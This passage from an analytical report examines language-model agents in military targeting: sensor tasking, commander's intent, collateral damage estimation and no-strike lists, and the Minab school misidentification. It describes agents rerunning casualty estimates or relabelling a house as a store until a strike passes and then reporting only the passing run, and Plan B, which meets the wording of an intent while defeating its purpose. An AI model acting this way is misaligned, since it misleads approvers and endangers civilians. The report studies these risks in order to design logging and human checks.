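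$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{none seen}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}$$

It is easier to see with 1,000 such farmhouses, of which 200 are occupied:

| | Brief look | Long watch |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied houses detected | 60 | 180 |
| Occupied houses missed | 140 | 20 |
| Total reports of "no civilians observed" | 940 | 820 |
| Share of those reports that are wrong | **about 15%** | **about 2.4%** |
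| Expected information gain | 0.15 bits | 0.59 bits |

Both reports would read "no civilians observed", and both would be true. But the risk that civilians are there is about six times higher after the brief look than after the long watch, because the brief look barely reduces the original 20%. The risk also depends on the starting probability. If that were 50%, the risk after finding nobody would be about 41% with the brief look and 9% with the long watch.

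The long watch gives more information, but the brief look can still make sense when sensor time is scarce. If the brief look takes five minutes and the long watch an hour, the brief look yields about three times as much information per minute. A scheduler that maximises gain per minute would therefore order many brief looks and produce many of the weaker reassuring reports. Seven brief looks would detect civilians about 92% of the time, but only if each had an independent chance of success. If the family stays indoors all day, seven passes over the same roof will all miss them for the same reason.

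Better analysis can't make up for poor sensor data, because processing a signal can't increase the information it carries, a central result of information theory that Hero and Kreucher cite. A language model may find other records about the farmhouse, but even a good description of the five-minute pass can't add to what the sensor recorded.

### Three ways to lose evidence

If an agent keeps the drone over the barn, nobody observes the farmhouse after dark. The closest test of how an agent's starting belief affects what it searches for comes from document searches. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about small collections of invented documents. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of trials in which the search turned up any contrary document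 was 55.5 percentage points lower when the user made the suggestion, and accuracy was 43.5 points lower. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Anthropic's Opus 5.

The effect may not be the same size with sensors, because a search that includes the suggested name tends to return documents containing it, while pointing a camera at a suspected target doesn't make the target more likely to appear in the image. But an order that begins "we think there's a launcher in the barn" gives an agent the same kind of starting assumption. The variation between models is a good reason to test each one.

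**Looks taken only to confirm.** An agent that suspects a vehicle is a launcher may check whether it is long and has several axles, but a bus might pass the same check. The agent learns little from a look that would probably give the same result whether or not its suspicion is right. A correct calculation of information gain would score such a look near zero, provided that the model includes buses as a possibility. Looking at the suspected target isn't biased in itself, because a sharp enough image could reveal the bus.

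In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency with a number game. A model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes more triples and is told whether each fits. All eleven models tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess at the rule instead of ones that would contradict it. Instructions borrowed from psychology, such as to try an opposite case, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

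**The agent's summary can omit something the sensor recorded.** The drone did pass the farmhouse at dusk and recorded a lit window, but the summary mentions only the two daytime passes. Xiao and Yu didn't test summaries, but they found a related failure in which models opened contrary evidence and still answered wrongly. In 45% of the trials where MiniMax M2.5 opened a contrary document after a wrong suggestion, it appeared to adopt the suggestion.

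Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence isn't a dependable remedy. When given that instruction, GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, although it opened contrary documents barely more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Buyers would therefore need to measure whether an agent's final conclusions are correct, as well as how often it looks for contrary evidence.

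### What is public about automated tasking

Public accounts describe software that flags objects, recommends where sensors should look and carries out collection plans. They contain much less evidence that language-model agents already redirect military sensors on their own, and Palantir's published examples for Maven don't show this.

- **Lattice** can recommend sending a drone when incoming data is degraded or confidence is low, according to Davidovic.
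- **Automated Sensor Operator**, from the company Overwatch Imaging, goes further. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Overwatch Imaging Releases ASO 12.0 Software Update* (2026) describes a mode in which operators mark search areas and objectives on a map before the mission. The software then runs everything from sensor tasking to the finished intelligence product. This is a vendor's feature and needn't involve a language model.
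- **Lockheed Martin** tested an agent on a simulated fuel problem. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *AI agent tested for use in UAV flight*, the system offered new plans within seconds, and once the operator had picked one, it moved the drone's tasks to another aircraft.

Researchers give their agents more freedom. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one plain-language instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) is a benchmark in which the agent can't see the full list of targets or the rule for judging success. It may have to move drones to gather missing information before it can complete or verify a task. This is close to the collection manager's problem, and the benchmark partly measures the agent's decision to stop looking.

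### People leave gaps too

None of this shows that human collection managers would do better. According to CSIS, some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Greg Davis, Overwatch Imaging's chief executive, told Seapower (2026) that the US Navy sometimes leaves data uncollected because it knows it can't review them. He sells a remedy for this problem, but his account fits what Cline and colleagues report about overworked Army staff.

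People also prefer to test what they already believe. The number game comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, which Jhaveri and colleagues describe. Only 6 of his 29 participants got the rule right on the first attempt, and the others had mostly proposed numbers that fitted their guess. A tired officer who is sure about the barn may keep the drone there all night and leave no record of having considered the farmhouse.

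A conventional scheduler could easily keep such a record. It already lists every possible look and calculates its value, so it can save the ones it declined along with their scores. An agent would need extra design work to do the same. *AerialClaw* (2026) has a language model write each next step in a form that people can inspect and other software can check before the drone acts. This gives a useful record of what the agent chose, but a model that generates one next step may never have listed the alternatives. If asked afterwards why it ignored the farmhouse, the model would give an explanation that might not match what led to the choice.

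A complete log can also be useless to a busy approver, because a scheduler may decline thousands of looks in an hour, most of them at empty fields. The log becomes readable if it is organized by the questions in the collection plan, with one row for each fact the strike depends on.

### What would let an approver notice a gap

For each of those facts, the target package would have to show:

- which sensors looked, when, for how long and in what conditions
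- how often a look of that kind finds what it is looking for, or a note that nobody has measured this
- what the looks found, including anything that points the other way, with a link to the original images
- which useful looks didn't happen, and whether the reason was cloud, a lack of sensors, a higher priority or the agent's judgement that it had enough evidence

"No civilians observed" might then become "one five-minute pass at 13:10 in clear weather; such passes detect people in about 30% of occupied houses; no look after dark because the drone stayed over the barn". An approver who reads this knows what to ask for, such as a look after dark. The detection rate would be the hardest part to supply, since it depends on the building, the weather and the time of day. If the rate for those conditions isn't known, "unknown" would be more useful than a number from tests in open desert.

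Ordinary software should fill in the details from flight records, as it should for the read-back of a drone's orders. People should also set some of the questions in advance, including who is in the buildings that the weapon could damage. The package would then contain an empty row for the farmhouse if no sensor had looked at it, even if the agent had never considered it.

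## Can a commander's intent serve as the instructions for an agent?

Staff can include a question about a farmhouse in a collection plan only if they think of it beforehand. Armies have an older way to prepare for the unforeseen. The commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates work out the rest. The Pentagon's orchestrator prize is based on the assumption that software can take goals in much the same form. Whether software can do this depends on what human subordinates add to the commander's words, because much of what they add never appears in the order.

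### Mission command

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces this approach to officers who reformed the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. They realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and wanted those commanders to be free to act on what they saw. The German army wrote the method, called *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

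A commander's intent states an operation's purpose and end state, and may also list key tasks that the force as a whole must accomplish. The Army wants commanders to write the intent themselves and, if possible, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask about it. It should be at most a short paragraph, because soldiers two levels down have to remember it.

The intent also sets the limits of "disciplined initiative", which the Army treats as a duty. Subordinates follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, then do whatever best serves the intent. They should weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and tell the commander first if there is time. If they are unsure whether to wait or seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act, as long as they stay within the intent.

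Commanders leave the intent incomplete on purpose, because no plan covers every possibility and detailed instructions would restrict the person who can see what has changed. The Army also tells commanders never to repeat in a mission order anything that standing procedures cover or that the force commonly understands. This keeps orders short for people who know those things, but an agent may not know them.

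Ulysses Grant's 1864 orders to William Sherman, which the Army reprints as a model, show how much a subordinate can add to a commander's instructions. Grant told Sherman to break up General Johnston's army, push into enemy territory and damage the enemy's war resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan early. In his reply, Sherman promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant doesn't ask for this in the passage the Army reprints. Sherman had apparently inferred it from the purpose of the whole campaign, and Grant could check the inference by reading the plan.

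### Keeping a road open for 48 hours

An agent would have to make the same kind of inference. Suppose a commander gives it this intent:

- Purpose: keep the field hospital supplied until the railway reopens.
- Key tasks: keep the valley road passable for supply trucks, and clear any blockage within an hour.
- End state: after 48 hours, the road is open and the hospital has a week's supplies.

The agent can task two drones, two engineer teams and the military police who direct traffic. It could break the goal down in either of these ways:

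| Sub-goal | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Spot blockages | One drone patrols the road while the other keeps watching a damaged dam upstream | Both drones patrol the road |
| Clear blockages | The engineer teams take turns, so one is always rested | Both teams stay at the roadside for 48 hours |
| Keep trucks moving | Police hold civilian cars for a few minutes while each convoy passes | Police close the road to civilians |

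Both plans satisfy the intent as written. Plan B would probably score better on any measure based on its wording, since the engineers would reach blockages sooner and the trucks would meet no traffic. Most commanders would still reject it because local people couldn't drive to the hospital, nobody would be watching the dam, and the engineers would be exhausted just as the next operation began. The commander didn't mention these concerns because an experienced officer would consider them without being told.

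A longer statement of intent helps only with failures that someone has foreseen. If the commander forbids closing the road, the agent could hold civilian cars for six hours at a time and still comply. A strict rule can also be wrong. If the hospital were about to run out of blood, the commander might well want the road closed for an hour.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) reports a real case of this error, from a test that gave small language models ten commands expressing a mission's intent. Some models sent several units to the east gate of a site, which satisfied the request but left other gates uncovered. Strict scoring counted this as a failure because it broke a coverage policy, while a looser method could accept it if overall monitoring continued. The result therefore depended on whether the scoring included a requirement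 the user hadn't stated. Gemma-2B, a very small model, passed every command under both methods, but ten commands are too few to rank models reliably.

### What human subordinates add

Officers fill the gaps partly from common training. Language models have learned from a great deal of public doctrine, and Army Cyber Command is now training agents for work roles that soldiers also fill, such as data engineer. According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, each agent must qualify in its role before it receives missions. But a qualification is weaker evidence of ability for an agent than for a person, because an officer who can do a hard job can usually do the easy ones, while an agent may not. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay in favour of commanding agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six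 attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

Subordinates also know their commander. An engineer who has worked for her for a year may know that she never closes a road to civilians without asking. The U.S. Army says people build this kind of trust through shared experience, with few shortcuts. Designers can store a commander's past orders and corrections in an agent's memory, which may recover some of this familiarity. But the commander also has to get to know the agent, and may have to start again when its underlying model changes. Under the Pentagon's plan to adopt new models within 30 days of their release, that could happen several times a year.

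Some plans that satisfy the wording of a commander's intent are illegal. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and found "critical gaps". Even a model that answered every prompt correctly might fail in the field, where the hard part is often noticing that a rule applies. For example, the vehicles in the queue at a roadblock may include an unmarked car carrying a patient.

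A subordinate can also question an order. The Army wants people to speak up even when they contradict someone of higher rank, and military law requires them to refuse a clearly unlawful order. Software can imitate the questions that come from doubt. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator that turns plain instructions into formal logic and estimates its own uncertainty. When that uncertainty is too high, the translator consults a second model and then, if necessary, the user. Many agents don't ask. In UserBench, a civilian test cited in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), agents tended to guess at missing details and fully matched the user's intent on only 20% of tasks. An agent that asks only when in doubt also wouldn't object to an order that is clear but unwise, and it might have no doubts about Plan B.

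Models sometimes refuse, but not in a way that helps a commander. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave language models a staff planning task, the provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence, with no message. These were all five briefs on one fictional crisis and four of the five on another. An officer who refuses an order can explain why, so the commander can change the order or correct a misunderstanding.

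### Should commanders give agents intent?

The main argument in favour is that language models can interpret ordinary language. Davidovic gives the example of an agent with the directive "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It could derive tasks for surveillance, threat identification and interceptor coordination, then reorder them when a new radar track appeared. An agent that loses its radio link also needs some purpose to fall back on, as a cut-off platoon does.

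The War on the Rocks essay takes this idea furthest. It argues that the Pentagon should organise agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and leave all the risk with people. Its evidence that agents can receive intent is what the author calls a hobby, in which dozens of agents in a home basement search for underpriced computer hardware. This shows that an enthusiast can get useful work out of agents this way, but the worst likely result of a mistake in that setting is a bad purchase.

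Davidovic sees the same ability as the danger. A commander who orders air superiority hasn't decided which radar track matters most. If the agent decides, human judgement has no real effect on that part of the operation. Her objection concerns lethal uses, and she supports it with argument and hypothetical cases, not an experiment. Commanders also leave such choices to human subordinates, so the strength of her objection depends largely on whether the agent would choose as a trusted officer would.

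Human subordinates don't always manage to work from a commander's intent either. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes a 2011 complaint by Rupert Hoskin, then a lieutenant colonel, about commanders who think staying out of the way is a virtue in itself. In his account, these commanders give poor guidance, notice too late that the work has strayed from their intent, and then take over.

Under Army doctrine, commanders should set the level of control according to factors that include training, trust, shared understanding and how unclear the legal and ethical questions are. By those criteria, a new agent on a targeting staff should get very little freedom. According to a 2017 critique from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, mission command arose when communications were poor, and always commanding through delegation is impractical. An agent at headquarters usually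 has a working link to its commander, so it can present its sub-goals for approval before it tasks anything, as Sherman presented his plan. When in doubt, such an agent should probably refrain from acting, the reverse of the Army's advice.

Army Cyber Command is more cautious than the essay, and its approach is closer to a list of permitted tasks than to mission command. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that people currently oversee all the work of the command's agents and that a board decides, task by task, what an agent may do alone.

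Another option is to pair the intent with limits that ordinary software can check. For the road, the limits might require that police never hold civilian cars for more than 20 minutes, one drone stays over the dam, and each engineer gets eight hours' rest in every 24. A program could then reject Plan B without having to infer what the commander wants. It could also alert the commander when the limits conflict with the goal. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates an operator's command into formal constraints, and a separate filter identifies any impossible part and sends feedback.

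*SOPBench* (2025) gives a reason to enforce such limits in code. It expressed the same rules as a program and as ordinary prose, gave agents only the prose, and found significant gaps in how well they followed the rules across 663 non-military tasks. But a limit prevents only the failure it describes. People should also write the most important limits themselves because, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the gap in meaning between plain language and its formal translation "remains unclosed".

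### What tests have measured

MA-Bench is the most direct public evidence on whether models can work from a commander's guidance. It covers mission analysis, the early stage of planning that Thunderforge's vendor says its software speeds up. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. Twenty models wrote briefs, which the testers cut off at 3,000 words. Another model then graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items from the experts. In one crisis, planners had to keep an operation to protect civilians separate from tentative plans for regime change.

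The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. The pooled results show where the models had trouble:

| What the brief had to include | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must or may not do | 71.9% |
| The higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66.2% |
| The tasks that the order states or implies | 41.5% |
| The information the commander needs before deciding | 30.7% |

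Models were much better at reporting the intent than at working out the tasks that follow from it, which is where Plans A and B differ. Some of this gap may arise because the experts wrote harder requirements for some steps than for others. But a second comparison showed a similar gap. Models met 58.1% of requirements when a single document contained the answer, but 33.4% when they had to infer it. At least 60% of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reader to notice because no sentence in the brief is wrong. Giving five of the models more computation for reasoning changed their scores only slightly and in no consistent direction.

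Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs for comparison, so 62% could be better or worse than a tired staff would manage. They asked four trained planners to grade a sample of the models' work, and the planners split evenly on 26 of 190 verdicts. If experts disagree that often about whether a brief meets a one-line requirement, they would probably disagree at least as much about whether a whole plan fits a commander's intent. Most of the team works for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge's agents, but these results are hardly favorable to its product.

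*IFPV* (2026) describes a group of agents that turns a commander's intent into a sequence of actions and checks it against hard constraints before execution. In simulation, the group raised mission success by 19.4% and cut average cost by 41.7% compared with a single model that planned in one step. These figures don't measure fidelity to the intent, and Plan B would do well on similar measures. The DASH trials had a related limit because judges scored whether plans were viable.

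*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes that there is little research on combining AI with doctrine-based planning. There seems to be only opinion on whether an agent that has lost contact with its commander would make choices the commander would endorse. A test would be fairly simple to design. Commanders would each write an intent, and three groups would turn it into plans: officers who had served with that commander, officers who hadn't, and agents. The organisers would change the situation halfway through, and the commanders would then mark the plans they would reject, without knowing who or what had produced them. The difference between the two groups of officers would show how much knowing the commander helps, and so how much an agent has to make up for.

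## Can collateral damage estimates and no-strike checks be automated?

Ordinary software can check some of the limits that protect civilians. It already does much of the searching and arithmetic in the no-strike check and the collateral damage estimate, but people still supply most of the facts. If an agent supplied those facts instead, a strike that should fail these checks could pass.

### Five questions and five levels

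The latest public edition of the US procedure appears to be the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition but still has a lesson on each of the same five levels, so the structure probably remains, though some details may have changed. Military schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands teach the same course.

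The method starts from five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Is the expected harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

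The analyst who makes the estimate must confirm that someone else has identified the target. The analyst then looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius, which is the distance beyond which the risk of harm falls below a set threshold, with an allowance for errors in aiming and in locating the target. The analyst draws this radius around the target to get a hazard area. If no protected place or other civilian object lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which restricts the attack further to shrink the area.

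| Level | What the analyst adds | What a "low" estimate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers almost every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, and a check for civilian uses of the target, toxic releases and flooding | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A radius for guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A radius for a particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
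| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, and usually a delayed fuse so that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead with that fuse |
| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | The attack as analysed, sometimes only by day or only by night |

At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open. A low estimate can therefore still leave some risk. If ten people stood just outside the hazard area, each with an independent chance of almost 10%, the chance of at least one serious wound would be close to 65%. The tables round the radii up, so the real risk should usually be lower. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and limits the damage to the buildings around them.

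Some targets go to level 5 whatever the earlier levels show, including "dual-use" ones such as a power station that serves both an army and a city. For each affected building, the casualty estimate is

$$C = \frac{A}{1000} \times D \times F$$

- $A$ is the affected floor area in square feet.
- $D$ is the number of people per 1,000 square feet, from a table of building types and times of day.
- $F$ is 1.0 or 0.25. For people inside a house near the target, it is 1.0 if any part of the house lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

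Staff add up the results for all the buildings and round up to a whole number. Under the 2015 instruction, they then compare the total with a casualty cutoff value, which the rules of engagement set for each operation. If the total is at or below the cutoff, the estimate counts as low, and a commander with authority under those rules may approve the strike. If it is above the cutoff, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides, unless they have delegated the decision.

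Defense Daily reports that the cutoff value was removed from US doctrine in 2018, so the current trigger may be different. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that such values mattered because they forced officials to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable.

### How no-strike and restricted-target lists work

Staff build the first version of a no-strike list by searching a national intelligence database for the codes that mark hospitals, schools, dams, places of worship and similar sites. They add places reported by allies, other government departments and anyone else who contacts them, sometimes by phone or e-mail. Each entry includes at least a name, an identification number, a function code and coordinates. The regional command approves the list and sends out updates, while the Defense Intelligence Agency looks for errors such as two identification numbers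 for one building or the wrong function code.

Staff keep a separate restricted target list, which records why each target is restricted and who can approve an attack on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commands to compare the lists whenever one changes, and to check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. Command systems can also show protected places as a layer on the map.

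A school that an enemy uses to store weapons can lose its protection. Staff then keep the original code and add a second one for the military use. Normally, only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve this change, with exceptions for urgent targets and for troops under fire. Adding a place to the no-strike list is easier, since a command may list a place at risk before anyone has verified it.

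An agent could be allowed to add entries to the no-strike list, but a person would have to approve every removal. Language models are well suited to adding entries. One could read an aid group's e-mail about moving its clinic into an old warehouse, and match the warehouse to a database record that spells the village's name differently. Someone would still have to verify new entries quickly, because an enemy could send false reports to protect a depot.

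### Lookup, calculation and judgement

| Task | Kind of work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target itself on the no-strike list? | Lookup | A complete and current list |
| Is a listed school inside the hazard area? | Calculation | Accurate coordinates and building outlines |
| How many casualties does the formula give? | Calculation | The size, use and construction of each building |
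| Is the building still a school? | Judgement | Recent evidence, and someone to weigh it when it conflicts |
| Who is inside at that hour? | Judgement | Observation of people's routines, which staff may not have |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Judgement | The value of the target at that moment, for which there is no formula |

As with weapon pairing, conventional software can handle the lookups and calculations, but many of the calculations depend on a judgement. Someone has to decide whether a building counts as a dwelling or a store before the software can look up its population density. An analyst can also base the level 4 radius on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that this choice can change the casualty estimate.

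The last row of the table is about proportionality, the rule in the law of war that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A casualty estimate covers only part of the expected harm and none of the military advantage. Suppose a strike on a missile launcher would probably kill one civilian. Given that same estimate, a commander might reasonably accept the harm if the launcher is about to fire on a city, but not if it is already a burnt-out wreck.

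The cutoff value only determines who may approve a strike, and a strike below it can still be unlawful. French joint doctrine (CICDE, 2014) likewise treats the method as a decision aid, not a restrictive framework. An agent that writes "proportionate" in a target package has gone beyond the estimate and made a judgement that belongs to the commander.

### What existing software does

Analysts already use accredited programs to estimate collateral damage in operations. The Joint Targeting School's five-day course trains them with one called DCIDE and supporting imagery. Students may take the practical exam with just a calculator, and they get 15 extra minutes if they do. The one-hour lesson on automation comes after the exams and doesn't count towards the qualification. The arithmetic is evidently simple enough to do by hand, and the course concentrates on choosing the inputs.

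Other programs search the database for protected sites, model how toxic plumes spread or estimate how much a wall would shield people from a blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that automated tools need accurate positions for protected sites and that some common sources of coordinates are too imprecise.

Public accounts of the Maven Smart System don't describe how, or whether, it estimates collateral damage or checks targets against no-strike lists. Slightly more is known about warnings of old data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" before a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon hadn't released its own findings by July, according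 to the Associated Press (2026). If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the outdated intelligence but didn't block the targets that relied on it.

### An agent that runs the check itself

Suppose the launcher is in a barn near an occupied farmhouse, and an agent has to find a way to strike it with a low casualty estimate. The house has 2,000 square feet of floor space, and the cutoff is one expected casualty. The densities in the table are invented, but the formula comes from the 2015 instruction.

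| Run | What the agent enters | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large bomb at night, with the whole house in the inner half of the radius | 2 × 3 × 1.0 | 6 |
| 2 | The same bomb by day, when fewer people are at home | 2 × 1 × 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | Smaller bomb with a delayed fuse at night, with half the house in the outer half of the radius | 1 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | **1** |
| 4 | Large bomb at night, with the house entered as a store | 2 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.8 | **1** |

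Runs 2 and 3 are legitimate because the method's third question is whether there is a less harmful way to attack, and the instruction has standard wording for limiting a strike to day or night. An agent that tries 200 combinations of weapon, fuse, direction and time might find a safer one that a tired analyst would miss.

Run 4 uses the same bomb at the same hour as run 1, so the family is in just as much danger. Only the description of their house has changed. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If one record calls the building a dwelling and another calls it a store, an agent that searches until it gets a low estimate will tend to use the record that produces one.

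The risk of passing a strike that should fail grows with the number of runs. If each run uses different but defensible inputs and has a 10% chance of passing such a strike, twenty independent runs would produce at least one pass about 88% of the time. Real runs would share much of their data, so the true figure would be lower. The lowest of many uncertain estimates is also too low on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

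Human analysts can also rerun an estimate until they get a convenient number, but each attempt takes them time. They must normally use weapon data from a weaponeer, and discuss other options with that person if the estimate is too high. An agent that does both jobs can try different weapon options until the estimate passes, without consulting anyone. If it then reports only the passing run, the approver sees an estimate of one casualty without knowing that an earlier run gave six. There is no public report of an agent doing this in a military system, but the published method was designed for people.

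Logging every run would reveal the problem. Ordinary software outside the agent's control would save the inputs, their sources, the result and any changes since the previous run. The package would show only the first and final estimates and every change to a fact about the surroundings. For run 4, it might read "farmhouse changed from dwelling to store on the basis of a 2019 record; estimate fell from 6 to 1". The Joint Chiefs of Staff already require analysts to record their assumptions and tell the commander about them, and this would extend that duty.

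It would be safer still to let the agent freely change the weapon, fuse, direction and time, but require a person to approve any change to a building's use, construction or occupants. If the agent uses the convenient record on its first run, the log won't show a search. To catch that, a second analyst could fill in the building data for a sample of strikes without seeing the agent's answer.

### Would automation make the checks more reliable?

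Automation could help most with targets that appear suddenly. For these, a pilot or forward observer may make a "field" estimate, usually spoken, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a degraded mode with more risk. Software might complete the full method in the time a field estimate takes. It could also repeat the estimate as new information arrives, apply the same rules to every building and check each target equally thoroughly, however many there are in a day.

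But the same consistency repeats any error in the data:

- **Stale records.** Images used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. A footnote in the instruction explains that this rule doesn't set a standard for refreshing the database. A program could therefore combine a recent picture of a building with a record of its use that is years old.
- **Missing entries.** Staff who have no target list or search area to guide them start with the capital and the largest cities, and reach towns of under 20,000 people last. A search returns "no match" for a building that isn't protected, but also for a village clinic that nobody has entered.
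- **False precision.** The method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, weapons that malfunction and secondary explosions. It also assumes rolling ground and soft soil, although the dangerous distance can be much greater on flat, open land. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that staff must never present the result as a precise casualty count, but a single number in a finished package can easily look like one.

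The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its estimates with the actual results of strikes, so their accuracy is hard to judge. It says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes, according to Defense Daily. Another Defense Daily article includes the argument that the estimates might be too high in some cases and too low in others. Correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act, and correcting underestimates would protect civilians.

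The best-known independent evidence on strike outcomes comes from a 2017 *New York Times Magazine* article, for which Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, and attributed many of the deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence. This fits a remark in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The formula takes the target's identity as given, so if the target is misidentified, the estimate can be calculated correctly and still be meaningless.

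One strike can't show whether an estimate was accurate, since an estimate of one casualty is compatible with none or five. A proper test would take several hundred strikes with similar estimates and compare the average estimate with the average number of dead and injured, counted independently. Logs of every run would supply the estimates, but investigators would have to visit the sites and talk to witnesses to get the counts.

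## What happens when an early identification is wrong?

Like the casualty formula, most later steps in targeting rely on an identification someone else made. A weaponeer picks a warhead for a "naval facility", a lawyer considers whether a naval facility is a lawful target, and an analyst calculates the hazard area around one. If the building is actually a school, all three can do their work correctly and agree, although none has checked what it is.

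Agreement among agents confirms a label only if they looked at separate evidence, and it can be hard for an approver to tell whether they did. If four agents read the same database field and each writes a paragraph about it, the approver sees four differently worded statements that the site is a naval facility. These look much more like four separate sources than the same field pasted four times would.

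### Why three checks can be worth nothing

Suppose staff develop 1,000 targets and misidentify 2% of them, or 20. Three checks follow. The expected number of errors left at the end is

$$E = N m \prod_{k=1}^{3} (1 - c_k)$$

where $N$ is the number of targets, $m$ is the share misidentified, and $c_k$ is the chance that check $k$ catches an error that got past the earlier ones. If each check examines fresh evidence and catches half the remaining errors, 20 becomes 10, then 5, then 2.5. If each check reads the target's identity from the same record, every $c_k$ is zero and all 20 errors remain.

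| The three later checks | Errors left out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All use fresh evidence, and each catches half of what remains | **2.5** |
| All use new aerial images, but half the errors can't be seen from the air | 10 |
| One uses fresh evidence and catches half, and two read the record | 10 |
| All read the record | **20** |

Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference between the first and second rows. In both rows, each check would catch half the errors if tested alone, but the later two checks in the second row find nothing that the first check missed.

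In the first and last rows, the approver receives a package that has passed three checks. If the checks never reject a correct target, about 0.25% of these packages are wrong in the first row and 2% in the last, an eightfold difference that the approver cannot see from the pass results alone.

Repetition can also inflate a confidence score. Say a building is equally likely to be military or civilian, and a report from a source that is right 80% of the time calls it military. The odds that it is military are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If software treats three summaries of that report as three independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gets 64 to 1, or about 98%, without any new evidence.

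### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The military had labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. Three news reports, Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, together show how long that label outlived the facts:

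| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the future school and the base in one compound |
| 2016–2017 | A fence, walls and separate entrances divide them |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | Others review the building several times, and nobody updates the database |
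| February 2026 | The site goes into Maven with its old label and comes out as a recommended first-day target |

The first two reports carry Bloomberg's journalism, which relies heavily on unnamed officials. Commercial satellite images independently support the account of how the site changed.

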